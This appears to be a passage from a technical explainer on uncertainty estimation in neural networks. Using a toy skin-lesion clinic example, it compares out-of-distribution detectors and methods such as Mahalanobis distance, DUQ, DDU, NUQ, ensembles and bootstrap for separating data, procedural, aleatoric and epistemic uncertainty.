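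A linear classifier is an imperfect upper limit. If OOD inputs form a ring around a class, no straight boundary can separate the two, but distance to the class centroid separates them perfectly. The limit also applies only to the last hidden layer. In the chest X-ray tests, earlier layers contained information about pacemakers that the last one had mostly lost. "Irreducible" therefore means the error is hard to remove with these particular features, and a different layer or network might do better.

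Even when the features contained the necessary information, the Mahalanobis detector used it poorly. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the familiar and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC on that OOD dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the vision transformers it nearly closed the gap to the Oracle. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using the training data alone, but on the transformers it improved little or not at all on the plain distance.

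The choice of directions did not transfer to other kinds of OOD input. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from outside the 1,000 training classes, made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. A user who does not know what kind of OOD input will arrive therefore cannot choose the directions in advance to get the 10-point gain.

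A one-dimensional example, which Li and colleagues use to make a related point about density models, shows why. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs have the same variance but a mean of 2. Scoring each input by its distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. If we know that the OOD inputs lie to the right, we can use $x$ itself as the score, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. If the OOD inputs have a mean of −2 instead, the distance score still reaches 0.855, while the specialised score falls to 0.079. Distance from the training data is a compromise across directions. It is less accurate on each kind of OOD input than a score specialised for that kind, but it avoids the specialised score's failure on the other.

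Adding the distance score to softmax confidence helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, which weakens the case for using both scores when the OOD inputs resemble the training data. Training with an extra class for "anything else" worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

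Larger networks and broader pre-training reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, up to a very large DINOv2 transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. On ImageNet-OOD, the Oracle's error fell slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest network. The best of six practical scores performed well below the Oracle throughout, and choosing directions with knowledge of the OOD data recovered much of the difference. Softmax confidence also improved: at a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, it accepted 66.2% of the textures with a ResNet-50 and 48.0% with the largest DINOv2 model.

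In a wider comparison of 54 networks, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy, up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, the pre-training data mattered more. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. But the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from the kinds of image the test counts as unfamiliar. A published result for a large pre-trained network can therefore overestimate its performance on inputs that really are new.

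This evidence suggests that preserving more information would solve only part of the problem. A feature map that kept every difference between inputs would also keep many irrelevant ones, and the largest avoidable error in Li and colleagues' tests came from irrelevant directions. The evidence does not directly refute SNGP or DUE, because those tests used standard networks without a constraint on distances.

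The Oracle can also help diagnose why a distance score fails. The clinic could collect a few hundred photographs of rashes and train a linear classifier to separate their features from those of its lesions. If the classifier fails on held-out photographs, a new distance formula is unlikely to help much, and the clinic should try an earlier layer, a network with broader pre-training or more detailed training labels. If the classifier succeeds where the distance score fails, the features do contain the information needed to separate rashes from lesions, but the score gives it too little weight. The clinic could then use the classifier to catch rashes and keep the distance score for inputs that nobody anticipated.

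## Telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones

The distance to the nearest centroid can be large because an input resembles two classes or because it resembles none. A clinic should order a biopsy if a lesion looks partly benign and partly malignant, but ask for another photograph if the one uploaded shows a carpet. The clinic cannot tell which response is right from a score that mixes ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) with unfamiliarity (epistemic uncertainty).

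Van Amersfoort and colleagues accept that DUQ's confidence mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity, but they describe how the network can express ambiguity by placing the centroids of two easily confused classes close together and mapping an ambiguous input near both. When they trained DUQ on points from two overlapping Gaussians, one per class, its confidence was lower in the overlap.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) objects that DUQ's outputs fall so quickly with distance that an ambiguous input between two centroids looks far from both. DUQ's confidence is then about as low for that input as for one unlike any class.

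Which account is right probably depends on the training data. If an input belongs to class $c$ with probability $p_c$, DUQ's expected loss is smallest when the output $K_c$ equals $p_c$. Both outputs should therefore be 0.5 for a lesion that is equally likely to belong to either class. In the toy example, the centroids are 4 units apart, and an input at the midpoint gets 0.368 for each class. Moving the centroids to 3.3 units apart would raise both outputs to 0.5, so the loss favors closer centroids when the training set has many ambiguous lesions. With few such lesions, the centroids could end up 8 units apart. An input at the midpoint would then get only 0.018 for each class, the same confidence as an unfamiliar input 4 units from one centroid.

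This argument also suggests that the sum of DUQ's outputs could separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Ideally the sum is 1 for a familiar input, however ambiguous, and nearly 0 for an unfamiliar one, but training does not guarantee either value. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) also uses class centroids with a weight matrix per class, and it defines separate measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric measure is higher in dense regions where classes conflict, and the epistemic measure is higher where there are few training examples.

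### The DDU procedure

Mukhoti and colleagues' own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), takes the two readings from different parts of the model.

1. Train a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, to limit feature collapse.
2. Run the training images through the network once and fit one Gaussian per class to their features, each with its own mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$.
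3. For a new input with features $z$, compute the density summed over the classes, where $\beta_c$ is the frequency of class $c$. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. If the density is high enough, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, ignore the entropy.

$$q(z)=\sum_c \beta_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),\qquad H(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

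The entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and it is largest when all classes are equally likely. In the toy lesion classifier, with the covariance from the Mahalanobis example, the two scores are:

| Position | Density relative to the benign centroid | Softmax entropy | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the benign centroid | 1 | 0.09 | Familiar and clear |
| A, at (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.09 | Familiar and clear |
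| C, at (2, 0) | 0.27 | 0.69 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| (4, 9) | below $10^{-70}$ | 0.09 | Unfamiliar |
| (2, 9) | below $10^{-70}$ | 0.69 | Unfamiliar |

A density threshold that accepts about 95% of lesions would be near 0.05, so A and C both pass and the entropy separates them. The last two inputs fail, and their entropies should not affect the decision.

One reason to ignore entropy at low density is conceptual. A carpet has no true probability of malignancy, so it has no aleatoric uncertainty to estimate. The other reason is that one network's entropy can be low by chance. Suppose two networks trained from different starting weights give a rash malignancy probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06. The remaining 0.63 is the mutual information, a measure of how much the networks disagree:

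$$\text{entropy of the average prediction}=\text{average entropy of the members}+\text{mutual information}$$

Mukhoti and colleagues use this identity to prove that if two inputs have the same entropy under the average prediction, the one that causes more disagreement must have lower entropy than the other under at least one ensemble member. Someone with a single network cannot know whether that network is such a member.

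DDU needs no OOD examples, input perturbation or layer weights. Unlike Lee and colleagues' detector, it gives each class its own covariance matrix, which improved detection in all of Mukhoti and colleagues' comparisons except those with house numbers as the OOD inputs. Separate matrices require more data, however. If a class has fewer images than features, the user has to add a small constant to the variances to make its matrix invertible, and the density can then depend heavily on that constant.

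### Why one model cannot serve both readings well

The softmax layer can still be useful, even though the fitted Gaussians also give class probabilities through Bayes' rule. The best label probabilities maximise $\log q(y\mid z)$, and the best density maximises $\log q(z)$. The usual way of fitting one Gaussian per class maximises the sum of the two, which may not maximise either by itself.

In the toy example, the Gaussians imply a difference of $4(z_1-2)$ between the two logits, but the softmax layer learned $2(z_1-2)$. This could happen if more lesions of both classes lie near the boundary than the Gaussians predict. At $z_1=3$, the Gaussians give a malignancy probability of 0.98 and the softmax layer gives 0.88. With the centroids fixed, the Gaussians could match the softmax layer only if their variance in $z_1$ were 2 instead of 1. That variance would make the density at (10, 0), relative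 to the density at the malignant centroid, about 8,000 times too high.

The conflict disappears if the features of each class are Gaussian and there is enough data. For real features, it is safer to take the density from the Gaussians and the class probabilities from softmax.

### The ambiguous-digit experiment

Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous examples, so a score can do well on them even if it can't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the handwritten digits of MNIST. They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothing as out-of-distribution inputs.

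Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but it could be high or low for the clothing. Density separated the clothing from the digits in a ResNet with spectral normalisation, but not in two networks without residual connections. Density did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones in any of the three networks, so DDU needs both scores. Because the networks differed in several ways, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

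They also trained the ResNet on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. With more data, the density of the test digits rose and the entropy stayed about the same, as one would expect if density measures epistemic uncertainty and entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. But some of the rise in density may simply come from better estimates of the covariance matrices. The plot extends to log densities hundreds of trillions below zero, which suggests that the matrices from the smallest sample were nearly singular.

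A more practical test used active learning, in which an uncertainty score determines which examples a person labels next. Ambiguous digits are a poor choice because their labels are partly random. Mukhoti and colleagues started each network with 20 clean digits and at each step added the five images with the highest uncertainty from a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous digits. When DDU's density chose the images, the network reached 70% test accuracy with 240 labelled images, while accuracy with softmax entropy peaked at about 50%. DUQ and SNGP also did much worse than DDU, but the mutual information of a three-network ensemble did well. The gap between DDU and softmax entropy was smaller when the pool contained only clean digits. Reaching 90% accuracy then took 160 images with DDU and 245 with softmax entropy.

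This is the best evidence for the criticism of DUQ, but the test was unusually hard for DUQ. The first 20 digits were all clean, so nothing in them would have led DUQ to place the centroids of easily confused digits close together. The pool also had 60 ambiguous images for every clean one, a far higher ratio than the clinic is likely to have.

### DDU's original detection results

Mukhoti and colleagues also compared DDU with other methods on standard OOD tests, using a Wide ResNet and averaging over 25 runs. The AUROCs from 2023 were:

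| Training data, OOD data | Softmax entropy | DUQ | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, small ImageNet photographs | 0.884 | 0.868 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.774 | did not converge | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
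| CIFAR-100, small ImageNet photographs | 0.815 | did not converge | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

The ensemble column uses the entropy of the average prediction. DDU beat the other single-network methods on every pair and roughly matched or beat the ensemble, with the same accuracy as an ordinary softmax network. Its lead over SNGP was only 0.002 on the pair with the most similar datasets, where CIFAR-100 was the OOD set.

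For networks trained on ImageNet, the OOD inputs came from ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because a ResNet classified them with high confidence. This selection put softmax entropy at a disadvantage. With a ResNet-50, DDU scored 0.713, compared with 0.514 for softmax entropy and at most 0.624 for an ensemble of three. With a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU scored only 0.543 and the ensemble up to 0.606. This fits a warning from earlier work, repeated by Gillis and Trappenberg, that the reliability of deterministic methods depends on the architecture and the details of training.

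### The disentanglement benchmark

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the separation on a larger scale. In their benchmark, a pair of scores counts as disentangled if each score correlates strongly with its own kind of true uncertainty and only weakly with the other kind. True epistemic uncertainty is not available for ImageNet, so they used OOD detection instead. The OOD inputs were ImageNet photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions at the second of five severity levels, which reduced the classifier's accuracy by 27%. For aleatoric uncertainty, they tested whether a score ranked photographs, each labelled by several people, in the same order as the entropy of those labels.

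Twelve of the methods, including ensembles and SNGP, produce a range of predictions for each input. Mucsányi and colleagues used the identity above to split the uncertainty of these methods, taking the average entropy as aleatoric and the mutual information as epistemic. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The supposedly aleatoric part was also almost always better than the epistemic part at detecting corrupted photographs.

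DDU calculates its two scores differently, so these correlations are not direct evidence against it. But its density had the lowest AUROC of all the methods on the corrupted photographs, at 0.675. The Mahalanobis detector had the highest, but this version used input perturbation and layer weights, and Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted those weights on the same corruptions at the same severity. Ensembles overtook it at the third severity level, and at the fourth and fifth it did worse than an ordinary softmax network.

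On the aleatoric task, almost every method's score had a rank correlation with human disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46, but the Mahalanobis detector's was close to zero. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as a strength, since the detector's score does not rise merely because a photograph is ambiguous. When they paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. This pairing uses the same basic idea as DDU and was the most promising in the benchmark, but its epistemic half, the Mahalanobis detector, depended on knowing the type of corruption in advance.

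The Mahalanobis detector did much worse than the other methods at predicting which ordinary ImageNet photographs the network would misclassify. DDU did not have this weakness, but that does not show that density predicts errors, because Mucsányi and colleagues used DDU's density only for OOD detection and chose the best available score for the other tasks.

DDU may have done poorly because ImageNet has too few training images per class. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and about 1,300 images are too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class without some correction. But Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 had the same shortage and did fairly well on ImageNet-O, so the kind of OOD input probably matters too. A blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, and a network trained to recognise dogs may well give it ordinary features. Results on CIFAR-10 would not have predicted this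 outcome, since the rank correlation between the methods' OOD results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was only 0.37.

Blur makes a photograph both more ambiguous and less familiar, so the corruption task does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) even uses a Mahalanobis distance as its aleatoric score, arguing that blur and partial visibility move features away from those of clean images. It also claims that the distance is not sensitive to gaps in the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the many tests in which such distances detected unfamiliar kinds of image. Distance rises for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, so users cannot safely call it aleatoric or epistemic unless they know what kind of unusual input to expect.

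### Later tests of the separation

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found the same entanglement outside image classification. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network. The correlations fell when the researchers removed the most uncertain cases, and they concluded that the models had learned to distinguish the two sources of uncertainty. That conclusion does not follow, because restricting the range of two related quantities usually lowers their correlation anyway.

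Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, are less critical of methods that predict a number instead of a class. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the target values from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate the true uncertainties. The average rank correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true epistemic uncertainty, measured as the spread of the functions that fit the data, was 0.42. For most of the methods, the correlation between the two estimates was between 0.33 and 0.57, so the correlation between the true uncertainties explains much of it. The estimates' correlation exceeded the true correlation by more when epistemic uncertainty also included the model's own error.

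The 17 methods did not include DDU. The result also may not hold for classification, because a network that predicts a number can have a separate output for the noise, whereas a classifier's aleatoric and epistemic estimates usually come from the same class probabilities.

Wizgall and colleagues provide some support for DDU's use of spectral normalisation. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation between their scores and the true epistemic uncertainty, including model error, by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, a more general form of regularisation, gave at most half that gain. Spectral normalisation made no difference for ensembles, whose epistemic estimates come from disagreement between networks.

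### One density for every epistemic source

Even when DDU works as intended, its density combines all sources of epistemic uncertainty into a single number. A photograph of a rare lesion type and a photograph from another hospital's camera can have the same low density. The clinic would need more examples of the rare type in the first case and more photographs from the new camera in the second, but it could not tell from the density which of the two it needed.

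*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DDU measures the uncertainty of the input but leaves the prediction as a single set of softmax probabilities. If the classifier gives a 0.3 probability of malignancy to a lesion whose features fall in a low-density region, DDU marks that probability as unreliable but gives no range for the true value.

Inputs can also differ from the training data in ways that a single distance does not reflect. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used red wines as OOD inputs, which a Mahalanobis distance detected with an AUROC of 0.98. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the AUROC necessarily fell, to 0.54. A classifier trained on both colours could still separate these wines with an AUROC of 0.95. Disagreement within an ensemble trained only on white wines gave an AUROC of 0.67.

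## Uncertainty from the data sample and from the training run

In ordinary linear regression, distance from the training data does measure data uncertainty, the variation that comes from having drawn this training set and not another. Suppose the model is correct, so the expected target is a linear function of fixed features plus an intercept, and the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. Keep the $n$ training inputs, redraw their targets many times and refit the model each time. The fitted value at an input $x$ then has the variance

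$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat y(x)\big)=\sigma^2\left[\frac1n+\frac{D^2}{n-1}\right]$$

where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the mean of the training features, using the sample covariance $S$.

This follows from writing the fitted value as the average training target plus the estimated slopes multiplied by the offset of $x$ from the mean. These two parts are uncorrelated. The average has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and the slopes have covariance $\sigma^2S^{-1}/(n-1)$, so the offset contributes $\sigma^2D^2/(n-1)$. An error in a slope has no effect at the mean of the data and a larger effect farther from it.

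With $n=101$ examples and $D^2=4$, the variance is 0.050 if the noise variance is 1 and 0.80 if it is 16. With 1,001 examples and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.005. The distance is the same in all three cases, so converting it to a variance requires the noise variance and the sample size. Within one dataset, both are constant, so ranking inputs by $D$ gives the same order as ranking them by data uncertainty.

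This distance is measured from the mean of all the data, not from the nearest class centroid. In the toy lesion classifier, lesions A and C both got a Mahalanobis score of 4, but their squared distances from the overall mean are 4.8 and 0. If a linear regression predicted a measurement such as thickness from the same two features of 5,000 lesions, its fitted value would have nearly six times as much variance at A as at C. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts this overall distance, which removes the quantity that measures data uncertainty in the linear model.

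Least squares also has a unique solution here, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others and the intercept, so every training run that reaches it makes the same predictions. Procedural uncertainty, which comes from random choices in training, is therefore zero.

### Local density and label noise

A similar formula holds for kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* uses it to build a method called NUQ. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, the estimated probability of class 1 is

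$$\hat\eta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K_h(x-x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K_h(x-x_i)}$$

where the weight $K_h$ falls with distance at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$. With many examples and a suitable bandwidth, the error of this estimate is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance

$$\tau^2(x)\approx\frac{C}{N h^{d}}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)\big(1-\eta(x)\big)}{p(x)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the true probability, $p$ the density of the training inputs, $d$ the number of features and $C$ a constant that depends on the shape of the kernel. The product $Nh^dp(x)$ is roughly the number of training examples near $x$, so the variance is the label noise divided by an effective number of neighbours.

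With 25 effective neighbours, the variance is 0.01 if the true probability is 0.5, and 0.0019 if it is 0.95. Two inputs in equally dense regions can therefore differ fivefold in data uncertainty. A density score such as DDU's gives them the same value because it leaves out label noise.

NUQ uses this variance to bound the extra classification error caused by a wrong estimate of $\eta$. The chance of error exceeds that of the best classifier by at most $2|\hat\eta-\eta|$, and a Gaussian estimation error has an average size of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. The epistemic score is therefore $2\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\tau(x)$, and the aleatoric score is $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$. With 25 neighbours and a true probability of 0.5, the epistemic score is 0.16, although the actual excess error is zero because either label would be wrong half the time. The score is still a useful measure of uncertainty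 in the estimated probability, but it overstates the effect on accuracy near a decision boundary.

In practice, NUQ has to estimate both the noise and the density, and it uses only the nearest neighbours to save computation. If implemented exactly as published, the algorithm returns zero epistemic uncertainty whenever all those neighbours have the same label, because the estimated noise is then zero. A photo of a carpet whose 20 nearest training images are all benign lesions would get the lowest possible uncertainty score. An implementation needs to set a minimum value for the estimated noise to prevent this.

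NUQ works on the features of one trained network. On CIFAR-100, its kernel classifier assigned the same label as the network to 97.5% of the images. This agreement is good evidence that the two classifiers make similar predictions, but it does not establish that they would change by similar amounts if the network were retrained on a newly collected dataset. NUQ's formula describes the variance of the kernel classifier with the features held fixed.

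### Why one trained network is not enough

A neural network learns its features, so they depend on the training set and on the random choices in the training run. A network trained on another sample might learn a texture feature that the first network lacked, which could change both the prediction for a lesion and the lesion's distance from the training data.

Suppose a network predicts the thickness of a lesion in millimetres. The clinic trains it twice on each of two datasets, and the four networks make these predictions for the same lesion:

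| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Dataset B | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The law of total variance splits the variance of the prediction into a procedural and a data part. If $T$ is the training set and $r$ the training run, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathrm{Var}_r(\hat y\mid T)\big]}_{\text{procedural}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_T\big(\mathbb{E}_r[\hat y\mid T]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

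If the four predictions are all the possible outcomes, each dataset's predictions lie 1 from their own mean, so the procedural part is 1² = 1. The two means lie 2 from the overall mean of 4, so the data part is 2² = 4. The total is 5, which is also the average of the four squared deviations from the overall mean, 9, 1, 1 and 9.

Suppose the clinic has only the first network, and its Mahalanobis score for this lesion is 4. If the other three predictions were changed to 1, both parts of the variance would become zero, but the first network, its features and its score would stay the same. The two parts therefore cannot be calculated from that score alone, since they are 1 and 4 in the original case and zero in the altered one. Linear regression doesn't have this problem because its theory describes how the fit would change with new targets, and a single dataset is enough to estimate the noise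 variance.

The split depends on whether we average over runs or datasets first, which is a matter of convention. Suppose dataset B had given 7 in run 1 and 5 in run 2, where runs with the same number start from the same initial weights. The formula would still give a procedural part of 1 and a data part of 4. If we averaged over datasets first, both runs would have a mean of 4, so the procedural part would be 0 and the data part 5. The results differ because the effect of the initial weights now depends on the dataset, and the formula above counts this interaction as procedural.

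Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) show in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* that averaging $m$ networks trained on the same dataset divides the procedural part by $m$ and leaves the data part unchanged. In the example, an average of five networks would have a variance of 4.2, but however many networks the clinic averaged, it would need more photographs to bring the variance below 4.

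### Measuring both parts by retraining

The direct way to obtain the two parts is to repeat the whole process that produced the network:

1. Collect several independent training sets of the same size. If new data are unavailable, split a large dataset into parts that do not overlap.
2. Train several networks on each set, with different initial weights and data orders.
3. For each test input, compute the variance of the predictions within each training set. The average of these variances is the procedural part.
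4. Compute the variance of the training sets' mean predictions, which estimates the data part.
5. Compare the uncertainty score of an ordinary, separately trained network with both parts across the test inputs.

For a classifier, the same steps apply to the predicted probability of each class.

With only a few runs per set, the mean predictions still contain procedural variation, so Step 4 overstates the data part by the procedural part divided by the number of runs. Subtracting this amount corrects for the overstatement. Sample variances also need a divisor of one less than the number of values. If the four predictions above are a sample and not all possible outcomes, the estimated procedural part is 2. The variance of the two means is 8, and subtracting 2/2 leaves a data part of 7. The earlier values were 1 for the procedural part and 4 for the data part, and the large change indicates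 that four networks can establish little about either.

Jiménez and colleagues call the distribution of predictions over training sets and runs a reference distribution, and they used it to test existing methods. Their synthetic dataset has a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and the target

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,x^4),\qquad x\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1.2,\,0.5)$$

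Between 0 and 0.4, the curve completes more than seven oscillations with very little noise. Above 0.4 it falls smoothly, but the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.16 to 1. Only about 18% of the examples lie below 0.4, so a training set of 100 has around 18 points covering all those oscillations. The networks also make systematic errors in that region, and variance does not measure systematic error.

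For each of three training-set sizes, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, changing only the initial weights. They compared the resulting variance with the disagreement within a deep ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset. The ensemble's estimate was much closer to the procedural part of this variance, which comes from the initial weights, than to the total.

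All members of an ensemble share a training set, so their disagreement estimates $\mathrm{Var}_r(\hat y\mid T)$ for that set and cannot include the variance between training sets. In the thickness example, a two-member ensemble trained on dataset A would give a variance of 1, although the total variance is 5.

They also tested seven other methods. The table gives average variances for the synthetic data and for a set of New York taxi trips, where networks predicted the logarithm of each trip's duration.

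| Source of the variance | Synthetic, 100 examples | Synthetic, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: retraining over datasets and runs | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble, which resamples the training data | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Evidential regression, which outputs its own uncertainty | 0.003 | 0.013 | not given |
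| Gaussian process on the raw inputs | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
| Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over weights | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples sets of weights | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

On the synthetic data, the methods' estimates differ from the reference in both directions. Jiménez and colleagues make the stronger claim that the estimates of all the methods fall systematically below it, but their own averages contradict this. With 100 examples, variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were all above the reference, the last two by factors of about 100 and 50. They attribute the higher Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the underlying function, not to a correct measurement of variance, and they may be right.

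Averages can also match by coincidence. At 500 examples, the evidential regression estimate and the reference were both 0.013, but the estimate had risen from 0.003 as the training set grew, while the reference had fallen from 0.041.

The synthetic averages also suggest that the ensemble missed some of the procedural uncertainty as well as the data uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues report that procedural uncertainty exceeded data uncertainty at almost every test point, so an ensemble should recover more than half of the total. It averaged about a sixth with 100 examples and less than a third with 500. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Jiménez and colleagues trained the reference networks for 500 passes through the data but list 50, 250 and 500 passes for the ensemble, apparently one value for each training-set size. A few inputs with very large variance could also dominate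 the averages.

The taxi experiment fits their account better. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets of about 12,000 each and trained five networks on each set. Their figures imply a procedural part of 0.0096 and a data part of 0.0033. The ensemble's 0.0083 is close to the procedural part and about two-thirds of the total, so leaving out data uncertainty was a moderate error on this dataset.

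Splitting a dataset also means that the experiment measures networks trained on less data. The taxi results describe networks trained on 12,000 trips, not on 1.2 million. If the clinic divided its 5,000 photographs into ten sets, each network would have only 500, and its predictions would probably vary much more than those of the network in use.

### The limits of the bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids the need for new datasets by drawing training examples at random, with replacement, from the existing one. Each resample repeats some examples and omits others, so networks trained on different resamples differ partly because of their data. Under suitable conditions, the variance across resamples approaches the variance across new datasets as the original dataset grows.

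A resample can contain only examples from the original dataset. If the clinic has no photographs of a rare lesion type, every resample will lack it too, although a new set of 5,000 patients might include several cases. The bootstrap is therefore least informative about unfamiliar inputs, which distance scores are meant to find.

In the experiments by Jiménez and colleagues, the bootstrap ensemble had slightly lower variance than the plain ensemble on both the synthetic data and the taxi trips. This is surprising, because the bootstrap members differed in their data as well as their initial weights, and each trained on a resample only 60% as large as the full set. The result supports their warning that the bootstrap underestimated the total, but gaps in the data, such as missing lesion types, cannot explain why resampling did not increase the variance. Something in the training procedure may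 have kept the networks similar.

A simple bootstrap also mixes the two parts, because each network is trained on a new resample and starts from new weights. Separating them requires training several networks on every resample. With 50 resamples and five runs each, that means 250 networks.

### Cheaper estimators

Two papers by Huang, Lam and Zhang reduce the number of networks needed by making stronger assumptions about training. The 2021 draft by Huang and colleagues gives three estimators, any two of which are enough to separate the uncertainty due to the data sample from the uncertainty due to the training run.

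The variance within an ordinary ensemble estimates the procedural part, and an influence function estimates the data part. The influence function measures how much the prediction at $x$ would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The sum of the squared influences divided by $n^2$ approximates the variance over new datasets. In linear regression with constant noise, this approximately reproduces the formula at the start of this section. For a network, computing the influences requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. The clinic's matrix would have 25 million entries, and ImageNet's would have more than a trillion.

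Their third estimator, batching, does not need this matrix. For example, the thickness network might have a data part of 4 and a procedural part of 1 when trained on all the photographs. Batching splits the photographs into five equal batches and trains one network on each. If the data part is inversely proportional to the number of examples, it rises to 20 in each batch, and adding the procedural part gives a total variance of 21. Dividing by five gives 4.2, the variance of a five-network ensemble trained on the full dataset. Subtracting a fifth of the procedural part, which is estimated from an ordinary ensemble, leaves the data part of 4. The calculation takes ten training runs.

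The estimate from five batches is very imprecise. If the predictions are Gaussian, a 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimated value. The method also assumes that the procedural part is the same for small and large training sets. In a synthetic problem with 32 input variables, Huang and colleagues estimated that the procedural part stayed almost constant, at 0.0035 with 200 examples and 0.0033 with 1,000, while the data part fell from 0.0017 to 0.0004. In Jiménez and colleagues' synthetic problem, however, the procedural part also fell as the training set grew. Huang and colleagues have since described some of the draft's assumptions as too restrictive.

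The 2023 paper starts from a theory of very wide networks, in which training barely changes the features. Suppose gradient descent trains such a network on all the data at once until it converges, with squared error and a small penalty for moving away from the initial weights. Let $s(x)$ be the output of the untrained network. The trained network's prediction is then

$$\hat h(x)=s(x)+a(x)^{\top}\big(y-s(X)\big),\qquad a(x)^{\top}=K(x,X)\big(K(X,X)+\lambda nI\big)^{-1}$$

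where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and targets, $K$ is a fixed kernel and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The only random part of training is the initial function $s$.

One can remove the procedural part by training a second network from the same initial weights, with every target replaced by the average output of untrained networks. This average is zero under a common way of choosing initial weights, and the formula then gives the second network's prediction as $s(x)-a(x)^{\top}s(X)$. Subtracting this from the first network's prediction removes $s$ and leaves $a(x)^{\top}y$. Under the theory's assumptions, two networks therefore give the same result as an ensemble of infinitely many.

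In simulations with 16 input variables and 1,024 training examples, Huang and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.0032 for a single network, 0.0012 for an ensemble of five, and 0.0007 for the corrected pair.

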